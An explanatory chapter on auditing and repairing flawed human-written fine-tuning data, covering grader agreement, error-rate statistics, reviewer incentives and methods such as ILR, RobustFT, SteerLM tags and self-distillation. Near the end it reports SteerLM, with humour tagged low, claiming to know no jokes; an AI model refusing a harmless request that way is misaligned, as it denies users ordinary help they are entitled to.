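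The usual measure of how well a model grades human-written responses is how often it agrees with people, which can overstate its accuracy. Wang and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 grade 397 human-written responses about images. Its grades matched a researcher's on all four criteria for 79.55% of the responses. Agreement was lowest for comprehensiveness, at 83%. But on that criterion the model gave the top grade to about 90% of the responses and the researchers apparently gave it to about 81%, so they would agree about 74% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.34. The researchers often complained that the model was too harsh, yet they gave low grades more often than it did, so the two were probably objecting to different responses.

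The four criteria in that test did not include accuracy, although the project's quality rules did. The project could therefore have checked accuracy separately, but a campaign that automated only those four criteria would miss the wrong date for the statue, just as the *Llama 2* checklist would.

Automatic checkers can also be too lenient. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents on model-made tasks, compared 110 verdicts from its automatic evaluators with human judgments. The evaluators were wrong twice, both times by accepting an incorrect answer. That kind of mistake matters more for training data, because nobody rechecks an answer that has passed.

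### What editing does to style

A reviewer who rewrites a response becomes one of its writers. If one reviewer rewrites 30% of the responses from 40 equally productive writers, the effective number of writers falls to about 10, the same as if the writers had pasted 30% of the responses from one chatbot. If three reviewers share the rewriting equally, it falls to about 24. The campaign's records would still list 40 writers unless they include who edited each response.

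A little editing can correct a model's style. Pęzik and colleagues found that early PLLuM models switched between Polish and English conventions for e-mails. In Polish, for instance, the line after the greeting starts with a lowercase letter and no comma follows the closing phrase. Fewer than 100 well-written e-mails were enough to make the tuned model follow the Polish rules. A model would probably learn a reviewer's mistaken rule just as easily.

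Polishing responses with a chatbot also brings in the chatbot's style. Pęzik and colleagues give an example of a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that opens with a literal translation of the English "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Polish writer would naturally use. A reviewer who checks only grammar would leave it in.

Model drafts can also change the content of answers. Wang and colleagues gave two groups of ten people the same 714 questions about images. One group could ask a model for a draft, with instructions to use it as a starting point and not copy it. The assisted group's answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time. Auditors who didn't know which group had written an answer found the assisted answers slightly more helpful overall and about equally honest. But on the 40 questions about understanding a scene, they judged the unaided answer more honest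 46.7% of the time and the assisted one 13.3%. Some writers had copied the model's invented details into their answers.

Automatic rewriting needs its own audit, even when the format is right. *ActReview* (2026) describes a pipeline that used authors' replies to rewrite criticisms from scientific peer reviews into more useful feedback, to use as training targets. People checked 500 of the rewrites, and a third person settled disagreements. They looked at whether each rewrite kept the original criticism and whether the evidence supported its suggestions, since a fluent rewrite can fail on either without readers noticing. They accepted 84.8% and judged the rest unsuitable.

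Comparing responses side by side can reveal weaknesses that reading them one at a time doesn't. For *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability, experts compared each of 1,302 human-written texts with three model versions and preferred a model's version in 137 cases. The project replaced those human texts, which is more drastic than editing them and changes what the model learns from.

### What an audit can tell

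An audit fixes very few errors. If 3% of 12,725 demonstrations are wrong, there are about 380 errors, and checking 300 demonstrations will find about nine of them. The audit's purpose is to help the developer decide whether the rest are worth looking for.

If auditors find errors in a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen responses, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible error rates for the whole set:

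$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Nine errors in 300 answers give an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval (*z* = 1.96) of about 1.6% to 5.6%, so the audit can't distinguish a set with 2% errors from one with 5%. If 1% of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so an audit that finds no errors only rules out rates above roughly 1%.

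The interval covers only the luck of the draw. Auditors also miss errors and raise false alarms. If they catch a share *c* of the wrong answers and wrongly reject a share *f* of the good ones, the best estimate of the true rate is

$$e = \frac{p - f}{c - f}$$

If auditors catch 75% of errors and never wrongly reject a good answer, finding nine errors in 300 answers gives an estimated true error rate of 4%, and the interval widens to about 2.1% to 7.5%. If they wrongly reject 1% of good answers, the estimate falls to 2.7%. If they wrongly reject 3%, all nine errors could be the auditors' mistakes.

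Developers can measure *c* by planting errors. If auditors find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were harder to find than natural ones, and an audit using errors like those would underestimate *c*.

Another way to estimate how many errors auditors miss is to have two of them check the same sample separately. Suppose one finds nine errors, the other finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second auditor found two-thirds of the first one's errors, so the eight errors on the second list are probably about two-thirds of the total. That gives a total of about 12, of which the two auditors together found 11. The method assumes that each auditor is equally likely to find any error. If both hold the same misconception, neither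 will flag the errors that reflect it, and the estimate will be too low.

Auditing demonstrations properly takes a lot of time. *QUEST* had ten people check 100 tasks with verifiable answers from its finished SFT data. Each task took more than an hour, because a single example could include over 2,000 lines of checking code. At the 50 minutes per review that CriticGPT's contractors needed, 300 reviews would take 250 hours. A developer can save some time by sampling more of the hard prompts, where errors are concentrated, and weighting the results to match those prompts' share of the data. But 300 responses spread over 40 writers is only seven or eight each, far too few to judge an individual. A single audit at the end of a campaign also can't show when a problem began, so developers use anchor prompts for that.

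For *Llama 2*, Meta collected 27,540 human-written demonstrations, and researchers compared 180 of them with samples from the model trained on such data. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. They concluded that Meta could spend more of its annotators' time on comparisons for RLHF and less on writing.

The check supports that decision better than it supports any claim about the demonstrations' accuracy. It gives no error rate, and a model can match its writers because both are good or because both make the same mistakes. Even an error audit of 180 examples would have been imprecise. If the researchers had found 18 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the error rate would have run from 6% to 15%.

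### Pay, speed and vendors

The first reason McAleese and colleagues list is that the contractors' reviews were short. The way a campaign pays reviewers can easily make this problem worse. At $10 per response, a reviewer who takes 15 minutes earns $40 an hour, while one who takes 50 minutes to run the code and check the manual earns $12. Paying per response also rewards approval, because approving an answer is quicker than writing feedback on a rejected one.

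Paying for each error found would reverse the incentive and produce trivial complaints. An hourly rate avoids both problems but gives reviewers no reason to work quickly. As a partial solution, the developer can plant errors, pay a bonus for catching them, and deduct it for false alarms on answers known to be good. People also shouldn't rate responses they wrote themselves. In the CriticGPT project, contractors usually rated their own criticism of a program higher than independent raters did.

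Writers who must redo rejected responses without extra pay have good reason to avoid difficult prompts and stick to short, safe answers that reviewers are likely to pass. The error rate might then fall while the demonstrations become less useful.

The incentives are hardest to control when a data vendor does the work. Wang and colleagues note that the writers and auditors are often employees of outside vendors rather than researchers at the AI developer. If a vendor's auditors reject much of its writers' work, the vendor delivers late. Meta's researchers checked some of the auditors' work and found it more than 90% accurate, so nearly a tenth of the verdicts could still have been wrong.

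*Llama 2* recommends checking data even when it comes from a vendor, because models trained on different vendors' data performed so differently. A developer can make this a rule by checking a random sample of every delivery and sending back any batch in which more than 3% of the sample is wrong. How well the rule works depends on the size of the sample:

| Responses checked | Chance of accepting a batch with 2% errors | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% errors |
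|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 26% |
| 300 | 92% | 6% |

With only 100 checks, a vendor that delivers 5% errors gets one batch in four accepted, and a vendor that meets the standard sometimes has to redo good work. Over a dozen deliveries, it would still be clear which vendor is better. The developer's checkers should also work from their own sources, because if they rely on the vendor's reference answers, a mistake in those answers will pass every test in the table.

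## Can training or the model itself make up for flawed answers?

Some wrong answers pass every check and end up in the training set, whatever the sample size. When people use the model, sampling at a low temperature reduces the effect of random errors by favoring the most likely answers. Researchers have also tried to limit the damage before then by letting the model replace suspect answers, marking each answer's quality in the prompt, or rewriting answers in the model's own words.

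### Iterative label refinement

A model tuned on flawed answers is often more accurate than the answers themselves, as in the experiments with weaker teachers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use such a model to repair its own training data. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has six steps:

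1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
4. Ask people to compare the new answer to each prompt with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer where people prefer the new one, up to a set share of the data. If they prefer more new answers than that, use the ones they are most confident about.
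6. Train a new model on the whole revised set, starting again from the pretrained model.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat what it has memorised. A model trained on the paragraph that dates the Statue of Liberty's dedication to 1868 may well give 1868 when asked the same question. The other model never saw that paragraph, so it is more likely to use the date it learned in pretraining.

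The comparison matters because the new answers are not always better. When the researchers replaced the same share of answers in each round without asking anyone, accuracy fell on every task. They suggest this may be model collapse, a decline others have seen in models trained on unfiltered model output.

Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as people choose the better answer more than half the time. This depends on how good the existing answers are. Suppose that a share *a* of the existing answers and a share *b* of the new ones are correct, independently of each other, and that when only one of the two is correct, people pick it with probability *c*. If every preferred answer goes into the data, the share of correct answers changes by

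$$(1-a)\,b\,c \;-\; a\,(1-b)\,(1-c)$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, this is positive for any *c* above 0.5. But if 90% of the existing answers are correct and the model gets only 60% right, people have to choose correctly more than 86% of the time, or the data gets worse. ILR is therefore better suited to poor data than to data from a carefully reviewed campaign, although using only the most confident judgments should help.

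### Small models as unreliable writers

The usual approach is to train the model directly on people's comparisons. Ye and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. A setting called *β* controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point.

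They tested both methods on GSM8K, on BIRD, and on SaferPaca, a mix of general instructions and refusals of unsafe requests. A small model trained on correct answers to half of each training set wrote flawed answers to the other half, and a second copy learned to make the comparisons. These answers then trained a larger model. ILR beat DPO in all four pairings of task and models. On GSM8K, where a model with 2 billion parameters wrote for one with 7 billion, the larger model solved these percentages of the test problems:

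| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO, a version for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The advantage is clear by the third round, but ILR gained only two points between its first round and its best one. The BIRD result is also hard to interpret because the researchers treated the dataset's own queries as correct, and Zhu and Choi's later audit found many of them faulty.

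DPO worked when the comparisons were always right, and it worked best with a low *β*. With unreliable comparisons, a low *β* let the model learn the judge's mistakes. A high *β* prevented this but kept the model close to the one it started from, which had already learned the writer's mistakes. ILR avoids the problem by retraining from the pretrained model each time. The researchers suspect that cDPO and similar methods did little better than DPO because they assume that mistakes in the comparisons are random, while a small model's mistakes are systematic.

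### Answers written in one to two minutes

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. Online workers answered 1,000 general instructions from Alpaca, with one to two minutes for each and no access to search engines or chatbots. In other tasks on the same platform, workers made comparisons, with 30 seconds to a minute for each. The researchers tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds with both ILR and DPO.

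One instruction asked for an explanation of a random forest. A worker wrote that it was a natural forest not shown on maps. The model correctly described it as a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and a participant chose this answer as the replacement. The mistake was easy to repair because the model could answer more accurately than the writer and the correct answer was easy to recognise.

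In both rounds, people were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one for more than 20% of the questions. ILR could replace at most 10% of the answers per round, or 200 of the 1,000 human answers in total. People chose the model's answers less often in the second round, but ILR still improved the model in both rounds. With DPO, the model improved quickly and then levelled off when *β* was low, and improved slowly when *β* was high.

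GPT-4o judged these results, and the workers' answers were mostly shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same instructions. Part of the gain could therefore come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

At 45 seconds per comparison, two rounds of ILR take 25 hours of people's time, about as long as writing the original 1,000 answers at 90 seconds each. The study didn't test whether the workers would have done better by spending twice as long on each answer.

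Ye and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may not represent RLHF with a separate reward model, and that people who are rushed may not make the same mistakes as people who lack the skill. Their participants judged the Alpaca answers fairly reliably even under time pressure. The researchers suggest testing harder tasks, such as competition mathematics.

### Letting the model find the wrong answers

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses no human judges. The model answers every training question twice, once directly and once through repeated rounds of reasoning and reflection. An item counts as clean if both answers are consistent with the one in the dataset, and as suspect otherwise.

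For each suspect item, the method adds the roughly three most similar clean questions and their answers to the prompt, and the model tries again. Given another prompt, the model then reviews this attempt alongside the earlier reasoned answer and gives a new answer. The method measures the model's confidence in its attempt by computing the SFT loss on the model's own words, which the researchers call response entropy. A low value means that the model assigned those words high probability. The method then trains on the clean items and the half of the corrected items with the lowest response entropy.

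The researchers corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers in five datasets. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Test | Untuned | SFT, 30% wrong | SFT, 70% wrong | RobustFT, 30% wrong | RobustFT, 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 | 37.3 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| ARC, school science | 82.7 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA, medical research | 72.0 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
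| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 87.2 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| FPB, tone of financial news | 75.5 | 79.7 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 76.2 or 73.2 |

The paper gives two different figures for the last cell. Ordinary SFT scored 47.5 on MMLU with 50% wrong answers, so the harm grew steadily with the noise. Larger models were no more resistant to the noise. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 70.3 to 40.3 on MMLU at 70% noise, and a Llama model a third its size fell from 54.9 to 38.3.

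Ordinary SFT lowered the model's scores, while RobustFT brought them back to the untuned model's level and usually a few points higher. Without a comparison to a model tuned on correct answers, we can't tell how much of the possible benefit RobustFT preserved. RobustFT's scores also hardly changed with the amount of noise, which suggests that the model itself supplied much of its own training data.

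As a simplified example, suppose that 30% of the answers to a four-option test are wrong, that a model answering each question once is right 65% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of the writers'. The model and the dataset agree on 49% of the items, and about 93% of those are correct. But the check also flags the 35% of correct answers where the model got the question wrong, and these are the items it could have learned the most from.

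Agreement between the model and the writer is better evidence that an answer is correct when their mistakes are independent. If they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, only 81% of the items they agreed on would be correct.

At 30% noise, removing the consistency check lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.3, and keeping all the corrected items lowered it to 65.7. Either change left the model at about its starting score. Removing the final review lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

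Luo and colleagues also conclude that a model cannot find the wrong answers without such a system, because asking it to select good items did worse than ordinary SFT. But in their table, this simple method beat ordinary SFT in nine of the fifteen comparisons with the Llama model and lost in five, although it did worse than the untuned model in all but one.

The researchers say the method is meant for open-ended text, but all five tests have short answers that a program can easily compare. Checking whether whole paragraphs agree would raise the same problem as measuring agreement between writers.

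### Tagging answers by quality

Developers can also keep bad answers in the training data and label them as bad. They add a tag to each training prompt that gives the quality or source of its answer. The model then learns *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the probability of response *y* given prompt *x* and tag *c*. When people use the model, the developer always sets the tag to the best value.

In the earlier example, one careless writer raised the overall error rate from 5% to 8.5%. If a developer tags that writer's answers "low" and the rest "high", a model that fits the data perfectly has a 5% error rate under the "high" tag. It can still learn vocabulary, facts and formats from the careless writer's answers, which it couldn't if the developer deleted them.

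*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations in which people had scored each response for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The researchers trained a model to predict these scores on a scale from 0 to 9 and used its predictions as the tags. When generating answers, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

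GPT-4 then scored the resulting 43-billion-parameter model against ChatGPT on 80 prompts. The model earned 79.7% of ChatGPT's total score when trained on all the Open Assistant data without tags. It earned 96.2% with people's scores as tags, and 98.1% after extra training on the 3,400 best examples. Replacing people's scores with predicted ones raised the result to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predictions smooth out differences between strict and lenient raters.

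Some of these gains probably come from length. The full model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Twelve volunteers also preferred the model to ChatGPT, by a smaller margin and with wide uncertainty. Setting the tag to 9 prompts the model to reproduce whatever earned high scores, including habits that raters like for the wrong reasons.

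A tag that names the source is cheaper because nobody has to score the answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. (Guan Wang is neither the Wang of OpenAI's misalignment experiments nor the one of Meta's MILO paper.) They marked each prompt with the model that had answered it, gave GPT-3.5's answers a tenth of the weight in the loss, and used the GPT-4 marker at test time. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average win rate on three benchmarks was:

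| Training data | Tags | Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations only | No | No | 64.5% |
| All conversations | No | No | 52.7% |
| All conversations | No | Yes | 60.5% |
| All conversations | Yes | No | 74.0% |
| All conversations | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |

Adding the 64,000 weaker conversations lowered the win rate by 12 points when the model couldn't tell them from the stronger ones, and raised it by 10 to 13 points when tags let it do so. This is the best evidence that tags help a model learn something useful from mediocre answers. But two of the three benchmarks compared models with GPT-3.5, and the answers came from two chatbots with recognisable styles, not 40 people. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that judging an answer by its source may be too simple.

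When people write the answers, the tag could be a reviewer's grade or the writer's identifier. Suppose that 10% of the answers are wrong and that reviewers give the top grade to 90% of the good answers and 40% of the wrong ones. About 4.7% of the top-graded answers are then wrong, which is roughly half the original error rate, and no data has been removed. Writer identifiers need more care, because if the best writers answered only legal prompts, the model has never seen their tag on a cooking question and its response to that combination is hard to predict.

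The model may also fail to follow the tag. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM training does nothing to ensure that a response matches the requested scores. Its revised version samples several responses and trains the model towards those that better match the scores. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM moved far from the SFT model and reached a very high perplexity, usually a sign of unnatural text. More recently, *Steerable by Design* (2026) moves such signals into pretraining and uses a SteerLM-style model as one of its baselines.

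### Rewriting answers in the model's own words

Training on a person's answer can harm a model that already works as an assistant, even if the answer is correct, because the wording is very different from what the model would write. The training then changes the model more than the content requires, and the model can lose other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

To prevent this, Yang, Pang and colleagues show the model each prompt with the human answer as a reference, ask it to write its own response, and then train it on those responses (*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2024). Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, by contrast, leaves the answers unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss.

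The researchers used Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. Before further training, it beat an older OpenAI model on 66.0% of 805 prompts and refused 88.9% of harmful requests that came with text designed to break its safeguards. Afterwards, the results were:

| Training data | Win rate, original answers | Win rate, rewritten answers | Refusals, original answers | Refusals, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
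| Dolly | 22.1% | 57.5–61.6% | 26.5% | 69.6–72.7% |
| LIMA | 41.3% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 27.6% | 65.1% | 52.7% | 86.2% |

The ranges for Dolly come from two wordings of the rewriting prompt. Rewriting prevented most of the damage, but the win rate still ended below 66.0% in every row, so by this measure, training on any of the three datasets made the model worse. Training helped more with specific skills. The model solved 29.4% of the GSM8K test problems before training on that dataset, 31.9% after training on the original answers, and 34.4% after training on the rewritten ones.

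Rewriting demonstrations can also remove what a model could have learned from them. Training on Dolly's original answers raised the model's score on a programming test from 13.4% to 17.1%, while training on the rewritten answers raised it only to between 14.0% and 14.6%.

The method isn't designed to correct mistakes. Its one check is for mathematics, where Yang and colleagues accept a rewrite only if its final number matches the original answer's, and otherwise train on the original. If the writer got the sum wrong and the model got it right, they still train on the wrong answer.

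Later versions add more checks. *RAFT* (2026) filters the rewrites by meaning, then chooses among the outputs of several models. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriting agent. Both are meant to keep the expert's content, which means keeping its errors too.

### Shared errors and tasks the model cannot judge

All of these methods struggle with a mistake that many writers share and the model can't recognise. Suppose a company has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the writers and reviewers all use an old page that says 30:

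- In ILR, both halves of the data contain the mistake, so both models learn it and propose it again. Splitting the data by writer would help if only one writer had the old page, but not if all of them do.
- RobustFT's untuned model doesn't know the company's policy, so its guesses rarely match any answer, right or wrong. The method would then replace both kinds with guesses and keep the more confident half.
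- Reviewers who trust the old page give the 30-day answers the top grade. A model that predicts their grades does the same.
- A rewrite puts the 30 days in better prose.

RobustFT works worst on tasks where the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because it relies on the model alone to detect errors. Luo and colleagues found that wrong answers did the most damage in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as history, healthcare and law. The method is as likely to flag a specialist's correct answer about a bridge the model doesn't know as it is to flag a false one. Discarding the correct answer might reduce hallucination, given what Gekhman and colleagues found about unfamiliar facts, but it would also waste the specialist's work.

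In ILR, people make the final decision, so it can work on tasks where the model judges answers poorly. It still needs a model that sometimes answers better than the writers, and people who notice when it does. On a hard medical question, people could replace a writer's clumsy but correct answer with the model's fluent but wrong one.

### The loss of variety

Replacing or rewriting answers also makes a dataset more uniform. If ILR replaces 20% of the answers from 40 equally productive writers, and the two models that write the replacements share one style, the effective number of writers falls from 40 to about 18. If one model rewrites every answer, the effective number of writers falls close to one. RobustFT's filter favours wording to which the model already assigns high probability, so it removes unusual but good phrasing first.

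Tags do less harm here because the other styles stay in the model, and a different tag can bring them back. The drawback is that the developer has to pick a default. When someone asked SteerLM for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, it replied that it didn't know any jokes. The researchers set humour to 0 in their tests.

A developer could rewrite only some of the answers. When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers, the model kept more of its earlier abilities as the share of rewritten answers rose. This suggests rewriting the factual and technical answers, where people want much the same thing, and leaving the poems and stories as written. The study measured mathematics, safety and helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much variety the original answers would preserve.
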